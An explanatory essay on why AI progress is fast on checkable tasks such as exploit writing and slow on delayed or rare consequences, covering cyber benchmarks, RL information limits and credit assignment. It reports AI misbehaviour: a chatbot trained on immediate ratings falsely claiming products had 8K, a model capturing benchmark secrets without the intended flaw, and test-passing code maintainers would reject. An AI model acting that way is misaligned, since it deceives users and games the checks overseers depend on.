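An exploit uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its security rules should forbid. Success is easy to define. The tester puts a secret in an isolated copy of the software, somewhere the rules should make unreachable, and the exploit works if it retrieves the secret. Attacking the copy can't harm anyone, and the tester can restore it after every attempt.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a sudden improvement between two Anthropic models released about two months apart. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment as a benchmark. A follow-up, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), found a similar jump on two newer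 academic benchmarks.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, working exploits | 2 | 181 | Carlini and colleagues |
| ExploitBench, flaws leading to full control, out of 41 | 0 | 21 | Cheng and colleagues |
| ExploitGym, intended flaws exploited, out of 898 | 15 | 157 | Cheng and colleagues |

Almost all of the 181 successful attempts against Firefox relied on the same two flaws, according to the system card, so they are closer to a few discoveries repeated many times than to 181 separate ones. The test also left out some of the browser's normal defenses. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models when Anthropic removed those two flaws.

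ExploitBench also gives partial credit, which Wei found missing from most benchmarks. It divides the work into 16 abilities and tests each with a program, so an attempt that gets halfway scores higher than one that gets nowhere. ExploitGym shows that even a secret file is not a perfect check. Mythos Preview captured the secret in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it had not used the flaw that the task was about, and it took a second AI model to identify those cases.

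The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures a wider set of hacking skills by how long the tasks take human experts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* focuses on the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which means growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The longest tasks are now too easy to show by how much, since Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

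A separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, summarized in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, estimated that these capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. AISI derives a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering in general from the work of METR, a research nonprofit. Hacking ability has therefore grown at roughly the same pace as programming ability.

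The newest result comes from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network AISI has built. It has stronger security than the institute's earlier networks, and nobody planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

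Performance also falls on unfamiliar material. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the older ones may have appeared in the model's training data.

Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the ability followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If so, exploit writing is better evidence that skills carry over between related checkable tasks than that direct practice produces them. The similar doubling times also support this interpretation.

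An easy check also helps a model while it is attempting a task, however it was trained. Carlini and colleagues describe how the model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to test the guess. It can be wrong fifty times and still finish with a working exploit. An agent that has to guess next month's traffic can't check its guess before it acts.

Errors in how a program uses memory are a large class of flaws, and standard tools can check almost perfectly whether a reported one is real. Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. No tool can determine how serious a bug is, so Anthropic paid security experts to review 198 of Mythos Preview's reports. The experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. This counts against a sharp division between skill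 and judgment, since rating a flaw means estimating what harm it could do. But security teams have long-established conventions for such ratings, which the model could have learned from human text.

### Design, from speed to taste

Design work ranges from tasks that a clock can grade to tasks where people simply disagree. Making a program run faster is at the easy end. A test suite confirms that the output is still correct, and the running time gives a score on a continuous scale, so even small improvements earn something. (Anthropic tracks its own models partly by such timings, which a later section takes up.)

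Wei's main example, Google's AlphaEvolve, depends on scores of this kind. It proposes solutions to a problem, measures them and improves on the best. One problem was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length one. It hardly matters here if the system does badly on new problems, which is the usual worry in machine learning, because the problem it practices on is the one people want solved. The same is true when a company wants to speed up one important program.

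Protein design is only partly easy to practise. A designer may want a protein that binds to a particular target, for example to block a virus. Software can predict which designs are likely to bind, and a trainer could use that prediction as a quick reward, but only a laboratory can establish whether they do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports laboratory evidence of binding for five targets. Specialized biology models helped supply sequences and choose the candidates. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of reporting in *Nature*.

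One success in nine is a useful rate for a chemist who can test many designs at once, but it is a problem for a trainer because designs with good predictions often fail. A model trained hard against the prediction could learn to exploit its errors, as happens with reward models. Rewarding only laboratory results would avoid this, but each round of training would then have to wait for an experiment.

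Waiting longer doesn't make visual design easier to evaluate. A program can check that the text on a poster is large enough and does not run off the edge, but not that the poster is beautiful, and people who look at it may never agree on that. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) leaves artistic work out of its classification because evaluating it rests on social norms and personal feeling. In Wei's terms, such work lacks the first property, agreement on what a good solution is. Developers therefore have to rely on raters' preferences, as in RLHF.

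### Computer use

Progress depends on more than whether a result can be checked. Patel's best example is computer use, in which an agent operates websites and applications through the screen as a person would. It is easy to check whether the agent ordered the right item from an online shop, yet in June 2026 Patel saw much slower progress in computer use than in coding or mathematics.

He says this is because a live website is not grindable. A trainer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a programming project, but cannot send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon will detect and block them. Even if Amazon allowed it, each purchase would be real, and prices and stock would change between attempts, so the trainer could not tell whether an attempt succeeded because of what the agent did or because the site had changed.

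Developers get around this by building replicas. Kourabi and Patel report that an imitation of a website often costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Two hundred would cost about $4 million, which a large developer can easily afford, so money alone does not explain the delay. The replicas take a lot of human labor, and each one covers only what its builders thought to copy.

Computer use also differs from coding in other ways, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of grindability. Patel mentions that pretraining data contains far less high-quality material combining images and text, and that an hour of video takes up about as much of a model's working memory as a million tokens of text. A fairer test would compare an agent's progress on sites that have replicas with its progress on similar sites that don't.

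Progress on computer use has been slower, but Anthropic's system card lists it among the areas where Mythos Preview went substantially beyond the company's earlier models. Patel thinks the problem may soon be solved, because models that are good at coding will be able to build accurate replicas themselves, which would also be good coding practice. The range of tasks that models can practise repeatedly can therefore grow as they improve, at least where the thing to copy is software. Patel doubts that this will extend to starting a business or winning a court case, where an attempt involves other people and may take years.

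### When checking is harder than doing

A deeper objection is that checking is often hard. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the difficulty of verification causes most of the inefficiency in the world's markets, broadly defined. He reasons that if people could easily recognize better ways of doing things, far fewer easy improvements would remain.

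Checking is sometimes harder than solving. Anyone can write a program that eventually halts, but no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. The common belief that checking is easier than solving comes largely from problems in the class NP, such as sudoku, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. The belief is probably right within that class, but we can't infer from it how many real tasks belong there.

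One reply is that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. A customer who wants a program that halts can reject any that looks doubtful, or demand a proof that it halts. The same approach works well for training. A trainer can reward only answers the checker can confirm, as with proofs in Lean, even though some correct answers will go unrewarded.

The reply is less convincing for claims that something will never go wrong. Once somebody has pointed out a flaw in a program, others can usually confirm it by demonstrating an attack. Confirming that a program has no flaws means ruling out every input an attacker might try. Fixing one flaw after another does not show that none are left. This is why exploit writing is so much easier to grade than secure programming, even for the same code. A formal proof can sometimes cover every input at once, but only for a property that somebody has stated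 precisely.

Wentworth's objection doesn't undermine verifier's law for sudoku, proofs and exploits, because the law concerns tasks that are easy to check and Wei never claimed that all tasks are. The objection does apply to checking all the facts in an essay, to the bison diet, and to most assurances of safety. It also applies to the claim that fifty retries will do no harm, because that claim covers every load the database might meet. A trainer could reward an agent for describing a specific situation in which the retries cause an outage, if a simulation can reproduce it. It would be much harder to reward an agent for being right that no such situation exists.

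## Why delayed and rare consequences give a model little to learn from

A trainer who can't prove that fifty retries are safe could wait a month before scoring the change. It would earn 1 if the service is still up and 0 if an overloaded database has brought it down. This reward would teach a model very little, even though everyone would agree on the result and could check it in seconds.

### The cost of waiting

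GRPO alternates between making attempts and updating the model, so each update must wait until the attempts are scored. The final stage of R1's training took 1,700 steps, and if scoring had taken 30 days at each step, that stage would have lasted about 140 years.

The trainer could start new attempts every day without waiting for the old ones to finish. But if the model were also updated every day, each result would come from a version thirty updates old. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a speculative essay on the blog beren.io, the training of a language model can stall or collapse when the attempts come from even a slightly different version of it, whereas older game-playing systems could learn from recordings of play from almost any date.

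Delay alone might be manageable. The same essay observes that reinforcement learning often brings strong gains in as few as ten steps, and ten monthly steps would take less than a year. But each step would need a large batch of month-long attempts run in parallel, and each attempt would have to give the model something to learn from.

### At most one bit per attempt

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt passes with probability p, its result carries on average

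H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01 it is only 0.08, because someone who already expects a failure learns little from seeing one. The length of the attempt doesn't appear in the formula. A 10,000-token attempt therefore gives at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token, and a million-token attempt at most a millionth.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives a model less information per token as attempts get longer. R1, an early reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, and Ord guesses that software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half would use about a million. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000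 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, and even late in pretraining, when the model can predict most of a text, each token still offers about 3. A million tokens of text therefore offer around 3 million bits, while a million-token attempt at a task offers one. Ord quotes Steve Newman's remark that a model learning to run month-long projects would get one bit a month.

Reinforcement learning compares even less favorably with pretraining when the model rarely succeeds. *bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's site, uses the example of a model completing "The sky is". Suppose an untrained model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the right next word. Pretraining shows the model the right word, which provides 16.6 bits of information. Reinforcement learning shows it only whether its guess was right, which provides about 0.0002 bits on average.

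These figures are upper limits, and some bits are more useful than others. Ord points out that it is almost always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded, but hardly ever useful to know the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Scoring partial success would raise the limit, though Ord doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

The beren.io essay takes the objection further by comparing reinforcement learning with training on every token of a model's own successful attempts, as in pretraining. The second method supplies far more bits than a pass mark but works less well. According to the essay, most of those bits concern incidental details of the text, whereas the single bit from a pass mark is entirely about the task. A strong base model is already close to the right behavior, so a few bits about the task are enough. Skills further from what the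 model can already do need many more, which is why developers first train it on examples that resemble the later tasks.

The two essays disagree about how wasteful reinforcement learning is, but expect it to have similar effects. Ord suspects that the shortage of information limits a model's breadth more than its depth. Pretraining taught models about fashion and Ming dynasty politics though nobody set out to teach them either, while reinforcement learning mostly teaches the task that supplies the reward. The beren.io essay likewise attributes uneven abilities to a reward that covers only some tasks. A reward for passing tests gives a model little information about how to prevent an outage next month.

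### How much the shortage slows progress

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used two charts that OpenAI published with o1 to estimate how much additional computing power improves performance. Using 100 times as much computing power to answer questions raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase in training compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 roughly fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

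Other researchers had estimated that using 1,000 times more computing power to answer questions improves a model about as much as using 100 times more for pretraining. Ord combined the two estimates and concluded that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning. Early increases added little to the total cost because reinforcement learning had started at around 1% of it. By July 2025, xAI appeared to be spending as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for Grok 4, so a further increase of that size would multiply the total cost.

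Ord thought the poor scaling was consistent with the shortage of information. A commenter objected that a constant inefficiency can't explain poor scaling. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computing power, its curve would shift to the right on a logarithmic chart but rise just as steeply. For the curve to be flatter, the inefficiency would have to grow during training.

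Ord accepted this, and the two agreed that longer attempts could be part of the reason. R1-Zero's responses grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so the total computation grew with the square of that number. A hundred times the computation then allows only ten times the steps, which halves the slope. Ord's estimate implies a slope a third as steep as that of pretraining, and the commenter guessed that the true figure was between a half and two-thirds.

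In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI recommends treating the 10,000-fold figure with caution, because it depends on slopes read from a small number of points and better algorithms can change the slope. In one study, a newer method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, although at a much smaller scale than o1. Epoch AI also notes that the cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling roughly five- to tenfold a year.

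In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning before cheap scaling ran out. The mathematical proofs of October and November 2026 show that progress on checkable tasks continued well after that. The exchange with the commenter may matter more for judgment than the headline estimate, because if the inefficiency grows with the length of an attempt, it is worst for the consequences that take longest to appear.

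### Rare harms

Suppose an action causes serious harm once in 1,000 attempts, and the verifier catches every case. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one harmful one is

1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.8%

In about 124 groups out of 125, no harm occurs, so the model learns nothing about it from those groups. A training run with 100,000 attempts would include about 100 harmful ones. Yet if agents take the same action a million times after release, they will cause about 1,000 serious harms.

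Raising the penalty doesn't help much. Suppose seven attempts earn 1 and a harmful one earns 0. GRPO gives the harmful attempt an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. Lowering the harmful attempt's reward to −100 leaves these advantages unchanged, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows along with the penalty. Training would therefore discourage corrupting one file as strongly as destroying a whole database. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division, which preserves the size of the penalty, but a single group can then overwhelm the others in its batch. *bits per sample* describes the same problem for rare successes, where the model gets almost no information for a long time and then a sudden spike.

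It is also hard to tell whether training has made a rare harm rarer. To compare a harm rate of p before training with a rate of q afterwards, a tester needs roughly this many trials of each version:

trials = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The factor 7.85 gives the test a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the answer is about 4,700 trials of each version. If each trial lasted a month, the tester would need 9,400 services running in parallel to get an answer that month. Other rates compare as follows:

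| Chance of harm | Bits per attempt | Groups of 8 with mixed results | Trials of each version to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 99.2% | 55 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57.0% | 430 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 7.7% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.8% | 47,000 |

Ordinary failures at coding tasks are near the top of this table, and serious accidents are at the bottom or below it.

### Which step was responsible

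When harm does occur, the trainer still has to work out what caused it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reviews 69 papers on this problem, which is called credit assignment. A solution to a school mathematics problem is 200 to 800 tokens long and has perhaps three to ten steps. Repairing a real software project can take more than 500,000 tokens and more than 100 turns, each consisting of a response from the model and a reaction from its environment. GRPO can separate the useful steps from the useless ones only by averaging over many attempts.

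By the trial formula, if asking a certain question raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, a tester needs about 385 attempts with the question and 385 without it to detect the difference reliably. If the question raises the chance only to 51%, the tester needs about 39,000 of each. Training doesn't require statistical significance, but with far fewer attempts, luck can easily affect the model more than the question does. Checking what a database can handle is probably closer to the second case, since the answer usually makes no difference.

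Zhang adds that few steps in a long attempt tend to be decisive, and that people often recognize them only afterwards. A step that looks bad in hindsight may have been the best choice given what the agent knew, or a sensible attempt to find out more. Most methods in the survey don't distinguish such steps from real mistakes. A trainer who wants good judgment needs to make that distinction, because the outcome of a decision doesn't always reflect how good the decision was.

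*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) shows how training can fail to reinforce a useful habit. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on two sets of tasks that required gathering information over several turns. The rewards rose during training, but the model didn't get better at choosing actions that would yield useful information, and sometimes it got worse. An informative answer increases the reward only if the model then uses it well, and this model often didn't, so good questions raised the reward little more than poor ones. When the researchers used a more reliable method of updating beliefs, informative actions correlated much more strongly with rewards. Knowing when to ask is one of the easier parts of judgment to check, but the model didn't learn it from a reward for the final result.

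### What would have happened otherwise

A trainer must be able to restore the starting point to compare an agent that raises the retry limit with one that asks a question first. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of reliable resets and irreversible actions, such as deleting an item from a live website, among the reasons it is hard to train agents in real environments.

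Without a second attempt, even a perfect record of events may not reveal whether an action helped. Zhang proves this with a small example, which carries over to the retries. Suppose an agent raises the limit on half of a company's services and leaves the other half alone, and no service goes down. Unknown to anyone reading the log, the services it changed are exactly those with a spare database. There are two possible explanations:

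- The extra retries are harmless everywhere, and the services with a spare would have failed without them.
- The old limit was fine everywhere, and the extra retries would have brought down the services without a spare.

The change helps on average in the first case and does harm in the second, but both cases produce the same log, so collecting more logs of the same kind would never show which case applies.

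A company could settle the question by randomly choosing which services get the higher limit. Medicine tests drugs this way, without having to return patients to their original condition and try again. Random assignment suits small actions that agents take often, and it could make much of everyday engineering judgment trainable. It helps much less with one-time decisions. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks what environment could make an AI as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson. Nobody can rerun Johnson's 1948 Senate race in Texas, and the next election will have different candidates and voters.

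### Replacing the late outcome with an earlier signal

Several remedies give the model feedback before the final outcome arrives. The oldest is a value function, a learned model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished attempt. Each step then gets credit for how much it changes the prediction. If raising the retry limit lowers the predicted chance of a good month from 90% to 60%, that step gets a credit of -0.3, and the trainer doesn't have to wait for the month to end.

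Results with language models are mixed. Zhang reports that one such method, AgentPRM, was eight times as sample-efficient as estimating the value of each step by rerunning the rest of the task. But when Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a value function, PPO did no better. Averaged over three models, both reached 64% on WebShop, an imitation online store, while on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, PPO reached 67% and GRPO 72%. The beren.io essay also reports that value functions have performed poorly for language models.

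Rare harms raise a more basic problem, because a value function learns from finished attempts. If its training data contains no outages, it has no basis for predicting one. To teach a model foresight, the trainer would need another model that already has good foresight.

A related approach rewards intermediate steps. In mathematics, Math-Shepherd continues a solution several times from each step and counts how many continuations reach the right answer. This works because continuations take little compute and the answer is known. Zhang notes that checking a single step is rarely possible for agents, since the value of a search depends on what it returns, and people may disagree about whether a clarifying question was helpful.

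Newer methods extract more from the final result instead. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step, and weights the two according to how low a probability the model assigned to its own response. Its method had the highest average success rates of those compared on ALFWorld and WebShop. Tasks on these benchmarks usually take 5 to 20 turns and end with a clear result, so the gains are little evidence of how the method would handle outcomes that arrive months later.

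Developers can also reward an early indicator that tends to go with a good outcome. For example, the code-completion tool Cursor Tab learns from whether programmers accept its suggested edits. This signal is quick and plentiful, since the tool receives more than 400 million requests a day. But a programmer who sees the tests pass would probably accept the fifty retries too, so the model would be rewarded for them.

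In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show that training on an early indicator can make a model's advice worse. They trained a chatbot to advise simulated customers, who could choose one of three products or buy nothing. The chatbot could see all the facts about the products, but the customers had to rely on what it told them. Buying a product that lacked a required feature counted as −1, buying nothing as 0, and buying a suitable product as up to 1, depending on its price. Training on ratings that customers gave right after the conversation steadily raised those ratings, while the real value of the advice fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted.

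The researchers then had another model simulate what happened after the purchase, and collected ratings only after customers had seen the simulated outcome. The ratings and the real value now rose together, and tests with human participants supported the result. An immediate rating depends on the customer's prediction of the outcome, which the chatbot can inflate, but it could not inflate the simulated outcome. These were small, artificial settings in which the facts about each product determined whether the customer would be satisfied, so the outcomes were easy to simulate accurately.

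### Learning from finished sessions

The information argument assumes that the trainer gets only a number at the end of an attempt. In practice, the trainer often also gets a good deal of text, such as an error message or a user's complaint. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) presents a way to learn from this text.

The model first makes an attempt as usual. The trainer then shows the same model the feedback and has it calculate how likely it would now be to write each token of the original attempt. The credit for a token is

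credit = log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

Suppose the model gave "50" a probability of 0.6 as the retry limit, but gives it only 0.06 after reading that the change overloaded a database. The credit is then log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3. Tokens whose probabilities the feedback doesn't change get a credit of about zero. Training moves the model toward the probabilities it gives with the feedback, so that next time it makes the better choice without the feedback. This is a form of on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed version of itself, using its own attempts.

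On competitive programming problems, a model trained this way reached 48.8% accuracy, versus 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. The model can also learn when every attempt in a group fails, as long as the feedback includes the reason. On very difficult problems, it needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to find solutions.

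Other researchers have applied the idea to longer experience and to conversations with real users. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), a model played six text games four times each, trained on what it had learned, and started the next round without its earlier notes. After five rounds, or 20 attempts per game, its average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message as feedback on each response. Training on real conversations improved the model's scores for alignment and following instructions without harming its other abilities. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that lets the developer train on records of a model's work without access to the user's systems.

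Patel sees this as a way to learn beyond checkable tasks, because it needs no verifier. A model could work with a user for a week, and if the user approved of the result, the developer could train the base model to act as the experienced version would. This looks like the most promising of these remedies for teaching judgment. An engineer's report on an outage might explain in several pages how retries overloaded the database, so a model could learn much more than a single bit from one rare event.

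The method still depends on what the model can understand. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the better-informed version of the model has to rely on its existing ability to interpret the feedback. If it misreads the feedback, it will teach the wrong lesson. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the approach can work because a model can sometimes judge text better than it can write it unaided.

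The record of a week-long session that ends with the user's approval contains nothing about an outage the work causes three weeks later. Someone would have to trace the outage to a change made in that session, perhaps among thousands of other changes, and add the report to the record. But Zhang warns that knowing the outcome doesn't by itself distinguish bad luck from a bad decision, so a model that learns from accident reports could come to avoid reasonable risks.

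### Practising in a simulation

A simulation can shorten the wait for consequences, restore the starting point and let the model try each alternative. Chen and colleagues trained a language model to simulate the environment. After each action by the agent, the simulator reasons about what would follow and describes the new situation. At the end, it decides whether the agent has succeeded. It also generates harder versions of tasks that the agent passes only some of the time. The table gives average success rates over three models trained with GRPO. WebArena, the third benchmark, uses realistic websites that are difficult to reset.

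| Agent's training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 real interactions | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| Simulation only | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| Simulation, then 5,000 real interactions | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

Simulated practice nearly matched real practice on WebShop, fell somewhat short on ALFWorld, and did better on WebArena, although success there remained rare. A short period of real practice afterwards improved results on WebShop and ALFWorld. The simulator was trained on recordings of real interactions, so even the agents in the second row depended indirectly on real data. Skills learned in one web environment carried over to the other, but performance dropped sharply when the researchers moved agents from websites to household tasks.

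Simulators written in ordinary code are more consistent. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 automatically generated environments, each with its own database. Agents trained only in these environments performed well on three outside benchmarks. Patel imagines a more ambitious version, "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its user's workplace and practises there. Patel cites EfficientZero as a precedent. After two hours of play, it could probably beat a human beginner at an unfamiliar Atari game, because it also played dozens of imagined games for each step of the real one. Patel calls the idea much more speculative for language models, since the world is far harder to simulate than a game.

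People are especially hard to simulate. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) compared simulated reactions with real data from studies that encouraged healthier behavior. The best language models predicted these reactions about as well as human participants did. But in two of the studies, even a few real observations gave better estimates of how people's states would change than human predictions did. Generating more than about 200 simulated samples per action brought little further improvement, and more practice can't correct a simulator that is wrong about how people behave.

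The same problem applies to the fifty retries. If the simulated database can handle any number of requests, every attempt that raises the retry limit will pass, and the agent will learn that raising it is safe, however much it practises. The model could learn a little from the harm rate of 1 in 1,000 in the earlier calculation, but it can learn nothing about the harm from this simulation, where the rate is zero.

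A builder who thinks of the overload can give the model much more to learn from than real life does by making every simulated month busy. Agents that raise the limit will then fail, and agents that ask first will pass. As long as the model sometimes asks, many groups will contain both results. Pilots similarly practise engine failures in simulators because few will ever experience one in the air. The builder also needs a fair idea of how often busy months occur, or the agent may learn to expect a disaster everywhere.

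Simulation can make rare dangers common enough to learn from, provided somebody has foreseen them. A model that builds its own simulation can include only the dangers it already knows about, but practicing on those may still be useful. For example, a model can know that retries overload databases and fail to think of it while repairing a program, and practice could teach it to use what it knows. The model would still need evidence from the real world to learn about a danger that neither it nor its developers have thought of, and that danger may appear there only once in a thousand attempts.

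## What a pass mark does not measure

A model learning to program gets quick checks and almost unlimited practice, but the tests cover only part of what makes code good. Training on them can leave the model's judgment unchanged, and sometimes makes it worse.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares two ways of grading the same work. The nonprofit gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The projects' programmers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average, and had written tests for their solutions. The model never saw those tests, and its code passed all of them in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions closely, leaving out attempts in which the model had found the human solution online. None of the 15 was good enough for the project to accept without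 more work.

Four of the 15 solutions passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting faults, and one still got the main function wrong. The 11 solutions that failed the tests had these faults at similar rates, except for errors in the main function, so passing was a poor guide to the rest of the work. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing solution, about a third of the time the original programmers spent on the whole task. The sample is tiny, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

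In a larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three software projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 tasks from those projects. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it.) The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems, and the solutions came from five models released between 2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which solutions were human.

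The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human solutions, so their verdicts are noisy. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't properly fix the reported problem.

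If training favors whatever the tests measure, this gap should widen over time. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. The gap itself is well established for these models, but the evidence that it was widening is weak. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests did not measure.

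METR leaves open whether the models could have produced acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the faults. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, but more recent ones appear to speed them up. The size of the speedup is uncertain because some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its raw data suggest.

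Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that works just as well. Training on such tests would reward a model for guessing the original programmer's incidental choices. In METR's sample, maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution to only one, though people had already screened that benchmark for unfair tests.

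A trainer can easily fix some of these gaps, for instance by having a program check formatting and add the result to the reward. Readability and documentation are harder to score without a person or an AI judge, which a later section discusses. Maintainers approve code before anyone has run it under heavy use, so even their approval is only an early indicator of the outcome.

### Knowing when not to answer

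A pass mark can also discourage good judgment directly. Suppose a right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 1% chance of being right then earns 0.01 on average, so the model scores higher by guessing than by admitting ignorance whenever it has any chance of being right.

Suppose GRPO samples eight attempts at a question and gets one right answer, six wrong answers and one "I don't know." The right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, so training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a confident wrong answer. Under this reward, an attempt that earns 0 can never score above its group's average, so GRPO never reinforces admitting ignorance.

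The trainer can change this by charging for wrong answers. Let t be the confidence that the model should have before it answers, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t). For a model with confidence c,

expected reward for answering = c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if c is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so a model that is 60% sure loses 0.6 points on average by answering.

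| Model's confidence | No cost for a wrong answer | Cost of 1 (t = 0.5) | Cost of 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| 50% | +0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 75% | +0.75 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.60 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, recommend stating the confidence threshold for answering in the question's instructions. The right threshold depends on the use. Someone brainstorming names for a shop loses nothing from a bad suggestion, while a pharmacist may want a threshold close to 1.

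The threshold also works within a GRPO group. If the model answers correctly in five attempts, answers wrongly in two and declines to answer in one, the total reward with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer is 5 − 6 = −1. The group's average is therefore below zero. Declining scores 0, which is above that average, so training makes it more common. This is the intended result, because only 71% of the model's answers were right (five of seven), below the 75% threshold.

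But penalizing errors can interfere with learning. If the model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, its best policy under this penalty is to decline every time. All eight attempts then receive zero reward, and the model never finds the occasional correct solution it could have learned from. A trainer who wants the model to solve harder problems therefore has a reason to let it guess without penalty.

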